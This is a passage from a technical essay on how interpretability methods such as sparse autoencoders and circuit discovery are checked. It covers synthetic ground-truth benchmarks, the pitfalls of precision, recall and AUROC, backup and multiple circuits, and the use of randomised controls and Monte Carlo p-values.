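where f_i is a planted direction, b_i is 1 if the feature is active and 0 if it is not, and c_i is a random strength, usually close to 1. About 20 features are active in a typical activation. An SAE trained on this data ought to end up with a latent along each planted direction. To check, the researcher takes each planted direction and finds the latent with the highest cosine similarity to it, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.

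Nothing is computed from these activations, so the test can show whether an SAE found a direction but not whether the direction is necessary or sufficient for anything. Testing that requires a model with an output. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, by Mohamed Abdessalem Bal, uses a very small model that compresses 32 input features into 8 numbers and then outputs a reconstruction of the 32. A researcher can delete a latent from the 8-number activation and see which of the reconstructed features change.

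### Compiled and specially trained transformers

Tracr (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) is a compiler for transformers. It takes a program written in RASP, a small language whose operations match what attention heads and MLPs can do, and outputs the weights of a transformer that runs it. The program determines what each component does. But Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, point out that these networks have little in common with trained ones. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and no two features share a direction. A search method could do well on them just by discarding the zeros.

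InterpBench is a set of 86 small transformers that Gupta and colleagues trained to follow known circuits. In 85, the circuit comes from a Tracr program, and in the other it is a simplified version of the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small. The researchers assigned each step of the program to a component of a new transformer. During training, they copied a step's value from a run on one input into a run on another, did the same with the assigned component, and adjusted the transformer's weights until its output matched the program's.

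An earlier version of this training never intervened on components that had no step assigned to them, so those components could still affect the output. Suppose the program computes 3x + 2, and the transformer adds up three components with values 3x + 2, x and −x, of which only the first has a step assigned to it. On an input of 1, the output is 5 + 1 − 1 = 5, which is correct. If we copy the first component's value from a run on an input of 4, the output becomes 14 + 1 − 1 = 14, as the program predicts, so there is no error for the training to correct. But copying only the second component's value from that run changes the output to 5 + 4 − 1 = 8, even though that component is outside the "known" circuit.

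Gupta and colleagues closed the loophole by penalising any change in the output when they replace an unassigned component. In the finished models, replacing such a component with its value from another input, or with its mean, has almost no effect, but replacing it with zero does. They take the effect of zeroing partly as a sign that the circuits may not be entirely true and partly as more evidence that zero ablation is unreliable. Training does let unassigned components add a constant, which zeroing would remove. The penalty also applies to one component at a time, so it can't rule out components that matter only in combination.

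Their reference lists are also coarse. They contain whole heads and MLPs but not the directions inside them. In the indirect-object model, each step corresponds to an entire layer of four heads.

### Known facts about the input

Board games offer a weaker sort of ground truth. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability with Board Game Models*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on transformers that had learned to predict moves in chess and Othello transcripts. The moves determine the position, so a researcher can check whether a latent is active exactly when there is a knight on f3. Precision is the share of the latent's activations that occur in such positions, and recall is the share of such positions in which it is active.

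Here the researcher knows the state of the board but not how the transformer computes its next move. A latent that tracks the knight perfectly may have no influence on the move. Its precision and recall are also fractions of inputs, not of components.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) applies two tests to explanations that GPT-4 wrote for individual neurons of GPT-2 XL. The observational test checks whether a neuron is active on all the strings that fit its explanation and on no others. The interventional test checks whether the neuron carries the concept to the output, by swapping its activation between inputs and seeing if the model's behaviour changes accordingly. Even the explanations with the highest confidence had high error rates on the first test, and the neurons showed little or no causal effect on the second. Since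 a model may spread a concept over many neurons, the result counts more clearly against the claim that a single neuron carries the concept than against the claim that it contributes.

### From a ranking to a score

Most circuit-finding methods score each connection, and the researcher chooses a cut-off. Precision and recall depend on the cut-off. Gupta and colleagues avoid this dependence by reporting the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen connection from the true circuit ranks above a randomly chosen one from outside it. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores 0.5.

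A method can have a high AUROC and still produce a useless shortlist, because true circuits are small. Suppose a network has 1,000 connections, 10 of which are real, and a method ranks 50 false connections above all 10 real ones. Each real connection still outranks 940 of the 990 false ones, so the AUROC is 0.95, but the top 10 contain no real connections. To include all 10 real connections, a researcher has to accept the top 60, which gives a precision of 17 percent.

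Gupta and colleagues used this measure to compare five search methods on 16 of their models. ACDC, which removes connections one at a time, did clearly better than a method that learns which nodes to keep (p ≈ 0.0004), though the two had performed about equally in an earlier comparison on a handful of tasks. Gupta and colleagues found no significant difference between ACDC and EAP-IG, a faster method that estimates effects from gradients, and concluded that EAP-IG is as good. That conclusion is too strong, because a comparison on 16 models can easily miss a moderate difference.

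### Ten components, nine of them found

Suppose nine components form a path that produces the output only if all nine work. A tenth component, the backup, produces the same output by itself, so the path and the backup are the two inputs of an OR gate. A method reports the nine path components and one irrelevant component, but misses the backup.

Nine of the ten reported components are real, and the report includes nine of the ten real components, so precision and recall are both 0.9. The reported set reproduces the behaviour when it runs alone, so F = 1. But if a researcher removes the whole set, the backup still produces the same output, so N = 0. An engineer who relied on this report to switch the behaviour off would fail.

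Other reports about the same network show how loosely the scores are connected.

| Reported components | Precision | Recall | F | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole path, one irrelevant | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| Eight of the path, backup, one irrelevant | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| Backup only | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 |
| One of the path, backup | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |

The reports in the top two rows have the same precision and recall, but only the second identifies a set whose removal stops the behaviour. The report in the bottom row gets perfect scores on both causal tests but omits eight of the ten components. A benchmark therefore needs both causal tests and a reference list.

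Suppose the reference list also omits the backup. The first report then includes all nine listed components, so its recall rises to 1.0. It appears to include every component and one false positive. No calculation based on the list could reveal that the backup is missing, but the removal test still gives N = 0.

Such an omission is easy to make when the reference list comes from experiments. Removing any one of the ten components has no effect, and restoring one at a time, with all the others replaced, has an effect only for the backup. A researcher who adds components until the set reproduces the behaviour can stop at the nine-component path, which leaves out the backup. Wang and colleagues found the backup heads in the indirect-object circuit only because they knocked out all the name movers together.

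Compiled networks and InterpBench's transformers should contain few backup components unless the program itself includes them. In a compiled network, the compiler placed every component. In InterpBench, if a backup kept the output constant after a change to the path it backs up, the transformer's output would differ from its program's, and training would penalise the difference. A method that routinely misses backups would therefore not score lower on the benchmark, although redundancy is common in ordinarily trained models.

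### Recovering frequent features and missing rare ones

Recall gives equal weight to a feature active on 6 percent of inputs and one active on three inputs in a million. In the more realistic version of Korznikov and colleagues' synthetic data, the features differ in frequency over roughly this range. They trained four types of SAE on this version, each with the correct number of latents (3,200) and the correct target number of active latents (20).

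All four SAEs explained about 71 percent of the variance. The TopK SAE, which keeps exactly 20 latents active for every input, recovered 43 percent of the planted features. The other three recovered between 7 and 9 percent. These were BatchTopK, which lets the number of active latents vary between inputs, JumpReLU, which learns a threshold for each latent, and Matryoshka, which trains nested dictionaries of different sizes. All four SAEs found the most frequent features and missed nearly all the rare ones.

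The feature frequencies explain much of the gap between 71 percent and 8 percent. They follow a log-uniform distribution between 10^−5.5 and 10^−1.2, so a few features are very common and most are rare. This distribution implies that the most frequent 7 to 9 percent of features supply between 50 and 59 percent of all activations, and the most frequent 43 percent supply nearly 99 percent. An SAE that recovered only the common features would therefore have low recall over features but cover the data fairly well. The relevant figure depends on the claim. For example, a search for a rare but dangerous behaviour needs the rare features, and the 71 percent does not measure how well the SAE recovers those.

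Frequency can't be the whole explanation, however. In a simpler version of the data, where every feature was active equally often, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka still explained about 67 percent of the variance, and BatchTopK had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8 for just 3 of the 3,200 features. TopK recovered 99.9 percent of the features. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that its fixed limit on active latents makes training less likely to find other ways of rebuilding the activations. The limit helped even though it was often slightly wrong, since the true number of active features varies between inputs with a standard deviation of about 4.5.

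They treat TopK's success as an artefact of the simple setup, because on real activations the usual scores made it hard to tell a trained TopK SAE apart from versions with frozen random parts. That comparison can't show how many true features TopK found, since nobody knows the true features of a real model. Their other synthetic test is evidence against the artefact explanation, because TopK also stayed ahead on SynthSAEBench, a benchmark with correlated features.

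| SAE type, 20 active latents | Variance explained | Average best cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 90% | 0.64 |
| JumpReLU | 84% | 0.44 |
| BatchTopK | 80% | 0.32 |
| Matryoshka | 77% | 0.31 |

On this benchmark, the four types rank in the same order by variance explained as by recovery. So reconstruction can give some indication of which SAE is better, even though an SAE can explain 80 percent of the variance and still have poor recovery.

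Korznikov and colleagues acknowledge that their synthetic features are independent of one another, and argue that realistic data would only be harder. But realistic data may be easier in one respect, because active features may interfere less with one another. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.1, so the other active features add noise of about 0.45 when reading a feature of strength 1. The same estimate for 160 active features in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B's residual stream is 0.26. The experiment refutes the general claim that good reconstruction guarantees recovery, but its recovery rate of 7 to 9 percent is not an estimate for SAEs on language models.

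### A matching latent that never fires

Cosine similarity compares a planted direction with the decoder, but the encoder determines whether a latent is active. Bal tested whether the two agree, using the 32-feature toy model, which had dropped its 10 least important features and represented the other 22 well. He trained TopK SAEs with 128 latents on the model's activations and matched each of the 22 features to its nearest latent. He then presented each feature alone 500 times and deleted the matching latent. If the latent was never active in those runs, he called it causally inert, since deleting a value of zero changes nothing.

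One SAE kept four latents per input and scored well on the usual measures. The other kept 13 and was deliberately made poor. He later repeated the whole experiment with stricter control over random variation in the computer's arithmetic.

| | Good SAE | Degraded SAE |
|---|---|---|
| First run: nearest latent inert | 2 of 22 | 17 of 22 |
| Second run: recovered (similarity of at least 0.90) | 22 of 22 | 18 of 22 |
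| Second run: recovered but inert | 2 of 22 | 3 of 18 |

The abstract describes the 17 of 22, or 77 percent, as features that had passed the 0.90 bar, but the detailed results don't support this. The 17 are nearest matches at any similarity, and the paper identifies only one of them, at 0.92, as above the bar. SAEs with these settings had recovered 11 percent of features on average. The second run therefore gives better estimates of how often a recovered feature is inert, 17 percent for the degraded SAE and 9 percent for the good one. But each estimate rests on one training run, and the degraded SAE's recovery rate moved from around 11 to 82 percent when the arithmetic changed.

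Some inert matches were almost perfect, including both in the good SAE, which had similarities above 0.999. To save space, the toy model stored certain features in pairs that point in opposite directions. Suppose feature A is (1, 0), feature B is (−1, 0), and the SAE has a latent along (1, 0). When only B is present, the activation is (−1, 0), and its dot product with the latent is −1. The encoder turns negative values into zero, so the latent does not activate. Bal's matching ignored the sign of the similarity, so this latent counted as a perfect match for both A and B. Every inert match that passed the threshold in the second run came from such a pair.

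This result depends partly on the scoring rule. Korznikov and colleagues keep the sign, so under their formula this latent would score −1 for feature B and could not count as a recovery. Bal also looked only at the nearest of the dictionary's 128 latents. Another latent that is slightly further from B's direction but on the correct side might respond to B. Showing that the SAE has missed B would require checking whether any latent is active when B is present.

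Steering gave the opposite result from deletion. For the two pairs in the good SAE, when Bal forced the silent latent to a negative value, the target feature rose 203 to 310 times as much as the other features changed on average. The direction can control the feature, but the SAE never produces a negative value itself, so this result is not evidence of how the SAE encodes the feature. A monitor that relied on the latent would miss the feature every time. This failure only requires two features to lie on the same line, unlike feature absorption, in which a more specific latent fires instead.

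Bal then applied the audit to a published SAE for GPT-2 small, using 83 concepts defined by handwritten prompts. Real models have no planted directions, so he estimated each concept's direction from the difference between prompts with and without it, and lowered the matching threshold to 0.5. Seven concepts passed, and the matching latent was inert for one of them. One in seven is compatible with a true rate of inert matches anywhere from under 1 percent to 58 percent. A single latent was the nearest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law, so scoring by nearest match could credit it with eight discoveries.

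### One function, many circuits

Precision and recall assume there is one correct list. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this assumption on networks small enough to search completely. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They ran every possible subnetwork with the rest of the network deleted and found 85 that gave the correct answer on all the test data.

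Méloux and colleagues next asked what each of the 85 circuits was computing. XOR can be built from simpler gates in several ways, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". They listed every way to read a circuit's neurons as logic gates that was consistent with the neurons' activations. They found 45,543 readings in total, an average of 535.8 per circuit.

Starting from the algorithm did not identify a single explanation. A search based on two candidate algorithms for XOR looked for groups of neurons that behaved like an algorithm's intermediate steps when values were swapped between inputs, the same kind of test that InterpBench uses in training. It found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

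The median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000 when the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, although the search covered only circuits that leave out more than 30 percent of the network. No network had exactly one reading. Training a network on several logic gates at once lowered the count, up to about four gates, presumably because the network had less spare capacity. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

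These counts overstate the number of different explanations, because a circuit and the same circuit with one harmless connection added count as two. The circuit search also tests only whether a subnetwork is sufficient, so circuits that each contain half of a redundant pair all pass. Requiring that removing a circuit also eliminates the behaviour would shorten the list. But the 159 matches passed a stricter causal test and still included two different algorithms, so the problem doesn't come only from lax counting.

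A benchmark may give a valid circuit an undeserved low score if the network contains more than one. Suppose two circuits of six connections both compute XOR perfectly and share three connections. If the reference list contains one and a method returns the other, precision and recall are both 0.5. A fair benchmark either lists all the valid circuits, which is feasible only for tiny networks, or trains the network so that the alternatives stop working, as InterpBench does.

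Knowing what function a network computes is also not enough to identify its mechanism. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) constructed two networks, one with feedback loops and one a simple chain, whose outputs have identical probabilities for every input at a chosen delay. They cannot be distinguished by input–output trials at that delay, however many are run, but recording one internal unit makes the correct network 20 times as likely as the other after about 17 trials.

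The same holds for trained language models. He et al. looked for the smallest set of attention heads that carries the answer in the indirect-object task. They copied the outputs of a set of heads at the last token from a prompt with a different answer, and counted how often the model switched to that answer. In GPT-2 small, three heads were needed for a success rate above 90 percent. In five models with the same architecture, trained alike except for their random seeds, two were enough. All six models were between 98.9 and 99.8 percent accurate. A reference list of heads from one of these models would therefore be wrong for another, even though the models behave almost identically.

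The count of three heads differs from the 26 that Wang and colleagues reported for the same task in GPT-2 small because the two studies test different things. He and colleagues edit only the last token and leave the rest of the model running, so a set of heads passes if it delivers the answer at that token. The heads that detect the repeated name earlier in the sentence have already run by then, and the edit copies their result. Anyone who uses a published circuit as ground truth has to match the intervention that defined it.

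He and colleagues extended the test to seven models of up to 7.6 billion parameters, using repeated sampling with a controlled error rate. They needed between 32 and 45,000 interventions to show that some set of a given size is sufficient, because finding one such set is enough. Showing that no pair of heads is sufficient took 100,000 to 300,000, because they had to rule out every pair in the model. To recall a country's capital, a model with 1.5 billion parameters needed exactly two heads, and two models from the same family with 0.5 and 3 billion needed exactly three. These results establish the size of the smallest sufficient set, but they don't exclude other sets of the same size or backups outside it.

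### What a benchmark can rule out

A toy network can refute a general claim by supplying a single counterexample. Such counterexamples show that good reconstruction does not guarantee that an SAE has found the true features, and that a cosine similarity of 0.999 does not guarantee that a latent responds to the feature it matches, at least if the score ignores the sign. They also show that more than one circuit can pass a sufficiency test. The toy network doesn't have to resemble a language model for these conclusions to hold, but it does for estimates of how often these failures occur. Finding 3 inert matches out of 18 in a toy network is therefore very little evidence about the rate in an SAE for Gemma.

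Gupta and colleagues regard InterpBench as a worst-case analysis, arguing that a method that can't find the circuit in a tiny model with one task will not find it in a large model with thousands. This is reasonable when the method causes the failure, but some failures come from the benchmark. The gradients in InterpBench models were very small, possibly because training had continued until every intervention gave the right result, and Gupta and colleagues suspect this hurt the methods that rely on gradients. Plain edge attribution patching is one of those methods, and its low score may be due as much to how the models were trained as to the method itself.

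A benchmark also fixes the correct circuit before anyone runs the method, so researchers can't adjust their idea of it to fit what they found. It allows comparisons that hand-built circuits could not settle, such as the one between ACDC and its rival method.

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, or MIB (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), extends such comparisons to ordinary language models. It covers four tasks and five models, one of them from InterpBench. One track ranks methods for finding circuits, and the best were those that estimate each component's effect and those that learn which components to keep. The other track ranks methods for finding the part of an activation that holds a particular variable. Distributed alignment search, which is trained with knowledge of the variable, came first, and SAE latents did no better than individual neurons.

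Only the InterpBench model comes with a known circuit. For the others, MIB measures how closely circuits of various sizes reproduce the full model's performance, so it measures F and not recall. On the ten-component network, a method that found the nine-component path and missed the backup would get a perfect score. Benchmark designers could catch that error by building in a backup and requiring each method to return a set of components whose removal stops the behaviour.

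## Comparisons with randomised controls

Most networks have no reference list of true components, so researchers run the same test on something arbitrary, such as a random latent or an untrained network, and compare the results. Each control can rule out only one rival explanation, so a result can easily beat one control and do no better than another.

### What each control holds fixed

Suppose ablating the hypothetical sentiment latent 512 does more damage than ablating other equally active latents. Latent 512 might still only reflect which words are in the review, in which case an untrained network would contain an equally good latent. Repeating the analysis on an untrained network would test this possibility, but ablating more random latents would not.

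| Control | What it holds fixed | Claim that survives if the real result is clearly better |
|---|---|---|
| Random direction of matched length | Size of the edit | The direction matters, not only the size |
| Latent matched on frequency, magnitude, layer and position | How often, how strongly and where the edit acts | This latent matters more than equally active ones |
| Random set of equal size | Number of parts removed | These parts matter more than a typical set of that size |
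| Shuffled labels | Activations, classifier and class sizes | The activations carry information about the label |
| Control task for a probe | Classifier and vocabulary | The classifier does more than memorise words |
| Randomly initialised network | Architecture and input texts | Training contributed to the result |
| Rotated activations | All lengths and angles between activations | Individual neurons matter, not only the space they span |
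| SAE with frozen random parts | Training data, dictionary size and sparsity | Learning those parts improved the score |

Matching a random direction on length is simple for steering, because the researcher adds a vector of the same length. It is easy to get wrong for ablation. The residual stream of Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 dimensions, so a random direction typically captures 1/√2304, or about 2 percent, of an activation's length. Removing that component changes almost nothing, so ablating nearly any latent will have a larger effect. A fairer control subtracts a random vector of the same length as the latent's contribution. It also helps to draw random directions that follow the covariance of real activations. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed an SAE's decoder to random directions, the SAE explained 57 percent of the variance with directions drawn this way and 43 percent with directions drawn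 uniformly.

Token position matters for a similar reason. If latent 512 is active on the last token, where the model outputs its verdict, and the control latents are active only on earlier tokens, the controls have less opportunity to change the verdict.

Shuffled labels and control tasks both test a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a property from the activations. Shuffling assigns the labels to texts at random, so even a very flexible probe should do no better than chance on new texts. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes a harder comparison, in which each word gets a random label that it keeps wherever it occurs. A probe can learn this task only by memorising words. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A probe that has only memorised that "dog" is a noun will easily beat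 the shuffled-label baseline, but its selectivity may be low.

Rotating the activations preserves every distance and angle between them but mixes the neurons together. An ordinary linear probe can use any direction, so it is mathematically guaranteed to do equally well before and after the rotation, and a tie is not evidence against it. The control is useful for a claim about a single neuron, such as "neuron 7 tracks French", because the researcher can check whether the best single neuron beats the best single coordinate of the rotated activations.

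### From control draws to a p-value

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* sets out a general test that works with any of these controls:

1. Choose the statistic T in advance, for example the fall in the logit difference, and compute its value T_obs for the real result.
2. Draw B controls at random.
3. Run the whole analysis on each control, including the step that selected the feature, to get the values T_1 to T_B.
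4. Count the controls that are at least as extreme as the real result, and compute

$$p=\frac{1+\#\{b: T_b\ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1}.$$

If the null hypothesis is true, the real result is another draw from the same distribution as the controls. Each of the B + 1 results is then equally likely to be the largest, so the real one is largest with probability 1/(B + 1). This is why the formula adds 1 to both counts. Otherwise, a researcher whose real result was larger than all three of their controls would report a p-value of zero.

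| Number of controls | Smallest possible p-value |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.091 |
| 20 | 0.048 |
| 100 | 0.0099 |

The test is valid for any number of controls, but using only a few limits what it can detect. With three controls, the p-value cannot fall below 0.25, however large the effect. With twenty, it can reach 0.048, but only if the real result beats every control. If even one control does as well, the p-value rises to 2/21, or 0.095.

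Researchers most often leave the selection step out of their randomised controls. Suppose a dictionary has 1,000 latents, none of which has anything to do with sentiment, and their measured effects differ only by chance. A researcher measures all 1,000, picks the latent with the largest effect and compares it with 20 latents drawn at random from the rest. The chosen latent beats all 20 by construction, so the p-value is 0.048 every time. To avoid this, the researcher can shuffle the sentiment labels, search all 1,000 latents again and record the largest effect. Repeating this 20 times gives a distribution of largest effects to compare with the original one. The researcher can instead select the latent on one set of texts and measure its effect on another, which takes less computation. This removes the advantage of a lucky measurement, but not the advantage of a latent whose removal damages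 every task.

### Self-correction latents and three control sets

McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, used random sets of latents as controls. They asked Llama-3.3-70B, a large chat model, to explain everyday and technical topics while they steered it towards something unrelated. In one case, they asked about probability and steered with a latent for body positions. The model sometimes interrupted itself with a phrase such as "wait, that's not right" and returned to the question. A second language model split each response into attempts and scored them. In 3.8 percent of responses, Llama started again and its last attempt scored higher than its first.

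To find latents involved in self-correction, the researchers paired each unsteered response with either its own prompt or a different one, and found 26 latents whose activity differed between the two. Setting all 26 to zero during steering lowered the self-correction rate from 3.8 to 2.8 percent. They then drew three random sets of 26 latents, matched on how often and how strongly they were active, and reused the same prompts and random seeds. With the random sets removed instead, the rate was 4.2 percent, not significantly different from 3.8.

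The controls test whether the 26 latents differ from others that are equally active. With three control sets, the smallest possible p-value for this test is 0.25. Generating more responses with the same three sets would not lower that limit, but adding seventeen sets would lower it to just under 0.05. Each condition had about 4,900 responses, and if we treat these as independent, a fall from 3.8 to 2.8 percent has a p-value of about 0.006. However, this tests only whether removing the 26 latents changed the rate at all.

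The controls may also have been poorly matched to the 26 latents in steered responses. McKenzie and colleagues measured how often and how strongly latents activated in unsteered responses, but they zeroed the latents in steered ones. While the model was off topic, the 26 latents were 4.4 times as active as in responses without self-correction, so zeroing them may have been a larger edit than zeroing the controls. Matching the controls on steered, off-topic text would settle this.

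The random sets did not go through the search. A control for the whole procedure would divide the prompt–response pairs into two arbitrary groups, run the same search for latents that differ between the groups, and ablate whatever it returned. A test on 20 new prompts partly fills this gap. The self-correction rate on these prompts was 5.0 percent, and ablation lowered it by 30 to 45 percent, so the effect is not confined to the prompts used to find the latents.

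The result supports a claim about the set as a whole, but not about its individual members. About half of the 26 members were more active on mismatched pairs, as a detector of off-topic text should be, while the rest showed little difference or the opposite pattern. Removing either group lowered the rate by a similar amount. McKenzie and colleagues did not expect this, and they claim only that the set contributes to explicit self-correction.

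### In-context-learning latents and twenty control sets

*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* describes a similar experiment with a far larger effect. In one of its tasks, each prompt defines an arbitrary code, for example that "produce" and "smell" together mean "find", and Gemma-2-2B has to apply it. The researchers selected the nine latents in a top-k SAE that were active on at least 90 percent of the prompts and consistently active across different codes. They kept only prompts that the model answered correctly, so accuracy started at 100 percent. Removing the nine latents at the last token lowered accuracy to 18.4 percent. Removing nine other latents with similar activation frequency and strength left it at 93.6 percent on average over 20 random sets, with a standard deviation of 4.0.

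The paper gives two p-values for this result, but neither comes from comparing the nine latents with the random sets. The smaller, below 10⁻³⁰⁰, comes from comparing accuracy before and after removing the nine. The other, 4.7 × 10⁻⁷, is close to what one gets by testing whether the random sets' average of 93.6 percent is below 100. That test shows that removing random latents also does some harm.

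The missing comparison is a Monte Carlo test of the nine latents against the 20 random sets. The random sets have a mean of 93.6 percent and a standard deviation of 4.0, so none of them can have fallen below about 76 percent. The figure for the nine latents is 18.4 percent, so no random set did as much damage. The p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, which makes the evidence look weaker than it is, because 18.4 percent is about 19 standard deviations below the control mean. A paper with few control draws should report this distance as well as the p-value.

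One weakness of the controls is that the researchers had already selected every latent that met their frequency thresholds, so each control must have failed at least one threshold. If they measured frequency on the same prompts, the controls were probably active somewhat less often, or less evenly, than the latents they were supposed to match. This can hardly explain a gap of 75 points, but it matters more for the smallest effect in the paper, on a task of copying random words, where accuracy was 95.7 percent after removing five latents of a ReLU SAE and 98.3 percent after removing the controls.

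### When the controls are destructive

Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, compared attention heads chosen by where they attend with random heads, in four tasks and three models of about a billion active parameters. Xu replaced the heads' outputs with the mean and measured the change in accuracy. Each comparison used ten random sets, each with the same number of heads from the same layers as the chosen set. The changes below are in percentage points.

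| Task and model | Chosen heads | Random heads (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a later year, Pythia | −69 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| Indirect object, OLMo | −32 | −6.6 ± 9.3 |
| Next in a sequence, OLMo | −81 | −57.5 ± 18.1 |
| Next in a sequence, Pythia | −38 | −21.0 ± 29.5 |
| Next in a sequence, OLMoE | −2 | −21.3 ± 31.7 |

In the sequence task, the model has to continue a series such as the days of the week. Removing the chosen heads lowered OLMo's score by 81 points, but removing random heads from the same layers lowered it by 57.5, a difference of only 1.3 standard deviations. The 81-point fall is therefore not proof that the chosen heads carry out the task. Xu attributes the large effect of removing random heads to the layers they come from. The chosen heads are concentrated in the earliest layers, which process the raw input, so removing almost any heads there can disable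 the model. In OLMoE, removing random heads did more damage on average than removing the chosen ones.

Matching the random heads to the chosen heads by layer exposed the problem. If Xu had drawn the random heads from the whole network, most would have come from later layers, and removing them might have done little damage, so the chosen heads would have looked special. Removing several early heads at once is too blunt a test to tell whether the chosen heads matter to the task, so a destructive control doesn't show that they are irrelevant. Removing one head at a time, or replacing its output with the value from a similar prompt, would make a difference between the chosen and random heads easier to detect.

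The indirect-object result shows why a single random draw is unreliable. In Xu's initial comparison, one random set of OLMo heads raised accuracy by 5 points, and he described the advantage of the chosen heads as essentially infinite. Over ten draws, random heads lowered accuracy by 6.6 points on average, and the ratio of the chosen heads' effect to the random heads' effect fell to 4.8. Ratios are unstable whenever the control effect is near zero. In OLMoE, the heads that copy names lowered accuracy by 18 points and random heads by about 0.5, for a reported ratio of 34. But the random draws had a standard deviation of 5.1, so their true average could easily be 3 points, which would make the ratio 6. The difference in points is a safer summary. With ten draws, the Monte Carlo p-value cannot fall below 0.091, so none of these results could reach 0.05.

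### Classifiers trained on a randomised BERT

To test whether training produced the structure that a method finds, researchers run the same method on a network with random weights. Controls within a trained network cannot show this. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* randomised all the weights of the language model BERT, ran 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews through it and averaged the activations over each sentence. Some of the main directions of variation in these averages correlated with the sentiment of the sentence at p < 0.05, and a simple probe predicted sentiment better than chance.

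The correlations result from testing many directions without correction, and the researchers expect them to disappear once that is fixed. The probe succeeds for a different reason. A random network still gives "terrible" and "wonderful" different vectors, and the average over a sentence still depends on which words it contains. The probe has probably found real information about sentiment, but that information came from the words and the network only preserved it. A shuffled-label control would not detect this problem, because the activations do predict the label.

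In a larger experiment, the researchers trained probes on every layer of the ordinary BERT and of 100 randomised copies, using 1,000 sentences. Probes on every trained layer did much better than random guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the randomised networks. The trained network's advantage grew in the later layers, so the result is weak evidence that training added nothing. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers outperformed those on the randomised networks. The other layers may still contain this information, since much of it is already in the token embeddings and survives random layers.

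A third experiment kept Pythia-160M's trained embeddings and randomised only the layers above them. A probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the model's representations of their names. It explained about 45 percent of the variance in the coordinates from the embeddings alone, but only 38 percent after the random layers. It did slightly better after the trained layers than from the embeddings, and by the end of the network its score was about 25 standard deviations above the random baseline. The claim that the trained layers add geographical information still holds, but they add far less than a comparison with random guessing would suggest.

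### SAEs on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this kind of control to SAEs. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and trained top-k SAEs on several versions of each:

- the ordinary trained model
- the model as it was before training
- a model whose weights were replaced by random numbers with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, with or without the embeddings
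- the trained model with fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so that the same word never had the same vector twice.

An automated test measured whether the latents were interpretable. One language model writes a description of a latent, such as "words about cooking". Another reads texts with some tokens marked and uses the description to judge whether the latent is active on the marked tokens. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

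In the largest model, the scores for trained and randomised versions overlapped across the layers, while the version with noisy embeddings stayed near chance. The test therefore fails when words have no consistent identity, but it can succeed without a trained network. The overlap is a finding about larger models and does not extend to every SAE. In the smallest models the randomised versions scored noticeably lower, and an earlier study of one-layer transformers also found a clear difference.

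Trained and randomised models did differ in what their latents responded to. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. In randomised models, latents tended to respond to one token or a few. In trained models, the spread increased from layer to layer, as we would expect if later layers represent more abstract properties. A latent in a randomised model that is active only on "dog" is a "dog" latent, so its high score is correct, but we can't infer from the score that the model learned anything.

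The result also depends on how the weights are randomised. Randomised models that kept the scale of the trained weights resembled the trained model more closely than the model at initialisation did. A difference between a trained network and its initialisation can therefore come partly from the scale of the weights rather than from anything the network learned. Some scores, such as "loss recovered", make no sense for a random network because it has no useful predictions for an SAE to preserve.

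### SAEs with frozen random parts

Korznikov and colleagues randomised parts of the SAE rather than the language model. Besides their synthetic data, they used real activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B to train SAEs and three restricted versions for comparison. In the frozen decoder version, each latent's direction is random and stays fixed. In the frozen encoder version, the weights that determine when a latent is active are random and fixed, but training can still adjust the threshold. In the soft-frozen version, each decoder direction can change, but its cosine similarity to its random starting point must stay at or above 0.8.

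If the standard scores measured whether an SAE had found the model's features, the ordinary SAE should have won clearly. The paper's headline figures are close:

| Score | Restricted SAE | Ordinary SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Predicting a concept from one latent | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |

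These figures come from more than one restricted version. The results below are for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, averaged over three training runs. Where a version had two ways of drawing the random directions, the table uses the one the paper chose for its main results.

| Version | Variance explained | Concept from one latent | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
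| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

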